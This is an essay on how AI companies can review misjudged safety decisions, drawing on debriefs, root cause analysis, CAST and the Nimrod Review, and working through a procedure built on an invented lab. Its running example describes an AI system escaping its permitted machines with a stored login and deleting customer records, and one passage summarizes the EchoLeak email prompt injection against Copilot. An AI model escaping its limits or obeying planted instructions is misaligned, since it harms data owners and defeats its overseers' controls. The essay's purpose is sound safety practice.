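Most outside investigations of AI incidents have examined why an AI system misbehaved. A company needs a separate procedure to find out why people misjudged the danger. Armies, airlines and hospitals have reviewed their own mistakes for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of these reviews work.

### Evidence from debriefs

In a debrief, or after-action review, the people involved in an event go over what happened and plan how to do better. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. By the larger figure, the average person with a debrief would do better than about 75% of people without one, rather than 50%. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli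 call this a 25% improvement, but it is a change in rank, not a 25% increase in scores.

Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, in which people can soon try a similar task again, whereas an AI company may wait years to learn whether it judged a rare danger correctly. They also counted a review as a debrief only if its main purpose was learning, so their results don't apply to reviews that decide whom to punish.

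Keiser and Arthur later analyzed 61 studies. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary written for child welfare agencies, they found that reviews work especially well when participants have an objective record of the event, such as a video. The Australian Catholic University rates this analysis as lower in quality, partly because its tests for publication bias gave mixed results.

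The two analyses differ on who should lead a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found larger effects with a facilitator but had very few studies without one, while Keiser and Arthur found that teams did better when they led their own reviews. Debriefs can fail to help. In the trial *Improving team coordination in primary-care settings via multifaceted team-based feedback*, 34 medical teams received monthly reports and structured debriefs for seven months. They didn't improve significantly more than 34 similar teams that received neither.

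*After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether people learn more if they review successes as well as failures. The participants were 98 Israeli soldiers learning to navigate a memorized route. After each exercise, commanders asked soldiers in one company only about their failures, and soldiers in the other about both their failures and their successes. Both kinds of review took about 15 minutes per soldier. Both companies improved over the week, but the one that also reviewed successes improved faster.

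This is modest support for reviewing successes. The result was only just statistically significant, and some other difference between the companies might explain it, because the army didn't let the researchers assign soldiers to the two methods individually. Before the experiment, the soldiers also explained their failures more fully than their successes, so people may seldom ask why something worked unless someone makes them.

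### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals investigate serious incidents with root cause analysis, a set of methods for finding out how and why something went wrong. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different patient received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

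Peerally and colleagues identify eight problems with how hospitals use root cause analysis. The name suggests that there is only one cause. Local staff usually investigate, without the training of professional accident investigators, and they may settle on whatever cause suits everyone. They tend to recommend weak fixes such as reminders, and hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommendations. Investigators also study incidents one at a time, so a hospital may spend heavily to prevent one rare event while leaving the conditions behind it unchanged.

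A Spanish-led review of 21 studies reached a similar conclusion, quoted in *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*, a page by TapRooT, which sells its own investigation method. The review found that root cause analysis is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective prevention in place. An AI company could therefore diagnose an error correctly and still repeat it.

The psychologist James Reason (1997) suggested that weak repairs such as "write another procedure" and "blame and train" persist because they reduce anxiety. They may not make a system safer, but people see that something is being done. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realized that the team was "discovering" mistakes it had already made twice.

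### Leveson's method

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) as an alternative to searching for a root cause. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, treats accidents as failures of control. Every safe system has people and devices that keep it within limits, and they need accurate feedback to do so. A CAST analysis has five parts:

1. Gather the facts, and identify the hazard and the limits that should have contained it.
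2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they receive.
3. For each person or group, ask what they were responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed reasonable to them.
4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in how people work.
5. Recommend changes, and assign people to carry them out.

Suppose the invented lab's AI system breaks out of its permitted machines using a login left in a backup script. A simple investigation might blame whoever left it there. A CAST analyst would also ask why the security team thought the access controls were sound. Perhaps the team reviewed only the access software, the IT department maintained the scripts, and nobody was responsible for checking them. Reprimanding one employee would then leave the scripts unchecked.

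Leveson objects to treating accidents as chains of events because some causes only make an accident more likely. A presentation hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, illustrates this with smoking. Some people who get lung cancer don't smoke, so someone who thought a cause had to be present in every case would wrongly conclude that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Production pressure at an AI company could similarly contribute to many bad judgments without being necessary for any of them.

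CAST is better at finding possible causes than at weighing them. An analyst may list thirty contributing factors, and the company still has to decide which ones, had they been different, would have changed the judgment. The substitution test can help with that decision. The two methods also differ in purpose, since Leveson wants investigators to go beyond assigning blame and learn about every factor involved. Attribution is compatible with this aim if reviewers attribute errors to causes rather than people and allow for more than one cause.

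### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe enough to fly, completed the year before. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

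Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

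The assumption was a fault in the risk model, because even 30 years of flying is weak evidence about rare dangers, and engineers had modified the aircraft during that time. BAE's failure to disclose the open hazards was a bad choice that also deprived officials of information they needed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

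Haddon-Cave knew about the fire when he reached that conclusion, so hindsight could have influenced him. But the open hazards were in BAE's own documents before the crash, and a hot air pipe had burst on another Nimrod in 2004. This evidence doesn't depend on how obvious the danger seemed afterward. He also named ten people he considered at fault, which a CAST analyst would probably not have done. Naming people can satisfy a legitimate demand for accountability, but it may make the next assessors less willing to record their doubts.

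The case also shows why people running a retrospective should find out what an independent reviewer actually read. An AI company could cite an outside endorsement as support for its judgment even if the reviewer based it only on a meeting and a summary.

### Incidents with AI agents

These methods were designed for accidents involving people and machines. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt them to AI systems that act on their own. They sort causes into three groups:

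- System factors come from development, such as training data, feedback and the developer's standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent notices information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The software's failure to filter the email was a system factor, and Copilot's access to an inbox that outsiders could write to was a contextual one. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need Copilot's activity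 logs, its written reasoning and documentation of its defenses.

Companies often don't keep such records for long. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an agent does riskier work. At a 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, the security specialist Kyriakos Lambros warned that investigations of AI agents fail if nobody has recorded, before the incident, what is needed to reproduce the agent's behavior.

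The framework explains why an agent caused harm, but not why people thought it wouldn't. In the invented lab, the stored login was a contextual factor. Whether the assessors should have known about it is a separate question that can't be settled from the logs.

### Record the judgment before the outcome

The following procedure combines these methods with the substitution test. Nobody has tested it as a whole on AI safety judgments, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

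Before the decision, the assessors should write down their estimate, their reasons, any dissent, the threshold for acting and what would change their minds. This first step is among the best supported, because people misremember their own forecasts and Keiser and Arthur found that objective records made reviews more useful.

The invented lab is deciding whether to take a precaution before giving an AI system access to its internal computers. Its record might look like this:

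| Item | What the lab wrote |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 2% chance of a serious incident in the first three months |
| Separate estimates | 1%, 2% and 5%, from three assessors working alone |
| Reasons | 20% chance that the system tries to leave its permitted machines, because it did so in two of ten simulated deployments; 10% chance that it gets past the access controls if it tries, because the security team found no way around them |
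| Dissent | The assessor who said 5% noted that the system looked for passwords in both of those simulations |
| Threshold | 3.3%, because the precaution costs 1 unit and an incident costs 30 |
| What would reverse the decision | A chance above one in three that the system tries to leave, or above one in six that the controls fail |

The last row follows from the threshold. If the controls fail 10% of the time, the risk exceeds 3.3% only if the system tries to leave in more than a third of deployments. Writing this down helps the assessors see how fragile their estimate is. Even if the true rate of attempts were one in three, ten simulations would show two or fewer about 30% of the time, so the lab might want to run more simulations before deciding.

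Lawyers may object that such a record could be used against the company. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents. A record could indeed hurt the lab if it shows that the lab believed the risk was 5% and did nothing. But this lab's record shows that the precaution cost more than the expected loss, which would help its defense under Learned Hand's rule. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence also generally prevents people from using a later repair to prove negligence, though many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation behind the repair. A company should agree with its lawyers in advance on what it will keep and for how long, since deleting records after an incident looks much worse than deleting them under an existing rule.

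### Establish the facts

The lab skips the precaution. In the second month, the AI system finds the login in the backup script, uses it to reach a customer database, and deletes records, costing the lab 30 units.

Reviewers should write a timeline of what happened and who knew what before they try to explain it. They should build the timeline from logs and messages where possible. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the NIST workshop that current records of AI incidents rely too much on second-hand accounts. Reviewers should also check that they have all the relevant material, as METR did when it sampled messages from the Hugging Face attack and found that most of the activity was missing.

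In this case, the script is two years old, so the weakness existed when the lab made its estimate. The reviewers find no message about it from before the incident. The manager who made the decision had put the risk at 2% in an email the day before.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research showing that people become defensive and share less when an evaluation can lead to punishment. But a lab can't credibly promise that nobody will ever be blamed, and keeping that promise would be wrong if someone had hidden a test result. Peerally and colleagues recommend that one group investigate to learn what happened and another handle discipline, with clear rules about when one should refer a case to the other. The lab could announce in advance that it won't punish honest estimates that prove wrong, but will refer concealment or falsified records to the disciplinary group.

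### Hide the outcome from some reviewers

Next, the lab removes from the file everything written after the decision. It mixes the file with four others, from similar decisions that ended without an incident, and gives all five to four reviewers who haven't heard about the deletion. In a small company, the reviewers may have to be outsiders, who will need enough access to judge the evidence.

Each reviewer estimates the risk in every case and writes down which facts mattered most. For the access decision, they estimate 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The reviewer who says 5% gives the same reason as the original dissenter. The reviewers learn what happened only after they have recorded their answers.

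Experiments on hindsight and outcome bias give strong but indirect support for hiding the outcome from reviewers. Nobody has measured how much this improves reviews at AI companies.

Reviewing the four uneventful cases also shows whether the lab reasoned better in them. An engineer examines the computers used in each and finds a similar stored login on one, which the AI system never looked for. The lab had recorded that decision as a success, but it was a near miss.

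### Apply the substitution test and search again

The reviewers now apply the substitution test. The manager's email shows that the lab believed its own figure, so there is no sign of a bad choice. Three of the four blind reviewers also gave figures below 3.3%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lab read its evidence reasonably.

That leaves the possibility that the lab should have looked further. To test this, the lab restores a copy of its network as it was before the decision and asks an outside security engineer to find ways around the access controls. The engineer doesn't know how the AI system got out and has one week, which the reviewers had agreed was reasonable for a decision of this size. On the third day, the engineer finds the login and ranks it second among six weaknesses.

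With this information, the blind reviewers put the chance that the access controls would fail at 30% instead of 10%. The risk was therefore 20% × 30%, or 6%, and the lab should have dealt with it.

Reviewers with unlimited time will always find some clue, so they may be tempted to call every surprise an error. Setting a time limit in advance guards against this, as does counting the other weaknesses the engineer reported. If the login had been fortieth on a list of equally plausible problems, a reasonable lab might not have reached it. The assessors may be tempted to call the error unforeseeable, so they should have to say where they would have searched, what the search would have required and why it would have found nothing.

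This part of the procedure follows mainly from how decisions depend on probabilities, but no experiment has shown that reviewers who use it reach more accurate verdicts.

### Give each diagnosis a probability

The evidence so far doesn't show which diagnosis is correct. The dissenting assessor worried about passwords, and the AI system did use one, so the lab may have misread its evidence. In that case, careful analysts with the same file would have agreed with the dissenter. Alternatively, the file may have supported a low estimate, but a reasonable search would have raised it. Possibly neither a better reading nor a reasonable search would have changed the decision.

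Before they saw any results from the blind review, the reviewers wrote down probabilities for these diagnoses. They then judged how likely each result would be under each of them. They thought there was a 20% chance that most blind reviewers would stay below the threshold if the lab had misread its file, and an 80% chance otherwise. They put the chance of the engineer finding the login within a week at 50% if the lab had misread its file, 90% if it had missed a findable fact and 10% if neither was true. Bayes' rule gives these results:

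| Diagnosis | At the start | After the blind review | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab misread its evidence | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| The lab missed a findable fact | 30% | 45% | 77% |
| Neither | 25% | 38% | 7% |

The reviewers first favored the dissenter's explanation, understandably, because they knew how the incident had happened. The blind review did the most to change their minds.

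The figures depend on guesses, so the reviewers should try different ones. If they had started 70% sure that the lab misread its evidence, and divided the rest equally, they would have ended with 37% for that diagnosis and 57% for the missed fact. The ranking would be the same, but they would be much less confident in it. Numbers also let reviewers see exactly where they disagree. If one of them accepts every figure except the 50%, the group can discuss that figure.

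Reviewers' interests can also affect the diagnosis, whether they are employees or outsiders. Peerally and colleagues warn that hospital investigators often omit causes they think the organization can't change. A lab can reduce this problem by choosing reviewers from outside the team and publishing their disagreements internally. It can also track how well each reviewer's diagnoses hold up, since one who attributes every failure to bad luck will eventually have a poor record.

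### Choose a repair

If the lab misread its evidence, someone outside the team should answer every written objection before a decision. If the lab missed a findable fact, it should search for hidden routes before granting access, and make one person responsible for stored logins. If it did neither, it should invest in monitoring and backups so it can recover quickly.

Suppose a search costs 0.1 units per decision. The lab found a stored login in one of the four uneventful cases, so it assumes that a search will find a route a quarter of the time if the second diagnosis is right. Removing the route would lower the risk from 6% to 2% and save 1.2 units on average. The search would therefore save an average of 0.3 units per decision if the diagnosis is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the diagnosis has a 30% probability of being right, the expected saving is 0.09 units, slightly less than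 the search costs. At 77%, it is 0.23 units, more than twice the cost.

The other repairs may still be worth making if they take little effort. Answering written objections might take only a few hours, and the dissenter's concern was reasonable even if the evidence didn't yet justify a 5% estimate. Reviewers should be suspicious if the only repairs they can agree on are a reminder and a training course. The lab could instead delete stored logins automatically, which would keep working when people are busy.

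Over twenty decisions, the searches would save about 2.6 units after subtracting their own cost. If that were the only benefit, a retrospective that cost more wouldn't be worthwhile. Full reviews are therefore best kept for expensive, surprising or instructive cases, including some near misses. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog post based on Leveson's CAST handbook, argues that organizations can learn more by analyzing fewer accidents in greater depth. The invented lab could still score all its estimates, which takes little work, and look for patterns in the scores that a few detailed reviews would miss.

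### Say what the diagnosis predicts

The last step is to write down what the reviewer expects to happen if the diagnosis is right, who will check, and when. Experts readily find excuses when their forecasts fail, and a reviewer can do the same when a diagnosis fails unless the written prediction was definite.

Waiting for another incident is a poor test. Over twenty similar decisions without any repair, the chance of no incidents would be about 54% if a quarter of the decisions had a hidden route and 67% if none did, so the lab would learn almost nothing from a quiet period. It would learn much more from the searches. If the diagnosis is right, the lab should find a hidden route in about five of the next twenty decisions, and the chance of finding one or none is only about 2%. Finding so few would be a good reason to reopen the case, unless the lab had meanwhile removed its old logins everywhere.

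The hospital that implanted the wrong lens could have done something similar. Its investigators thought that having two lenses in the room was part of the problem. In the months after the new protocol began, they could have counted how often there were still two lenses in the room, to find out whether the protocol was working before another patient needed a second operation.
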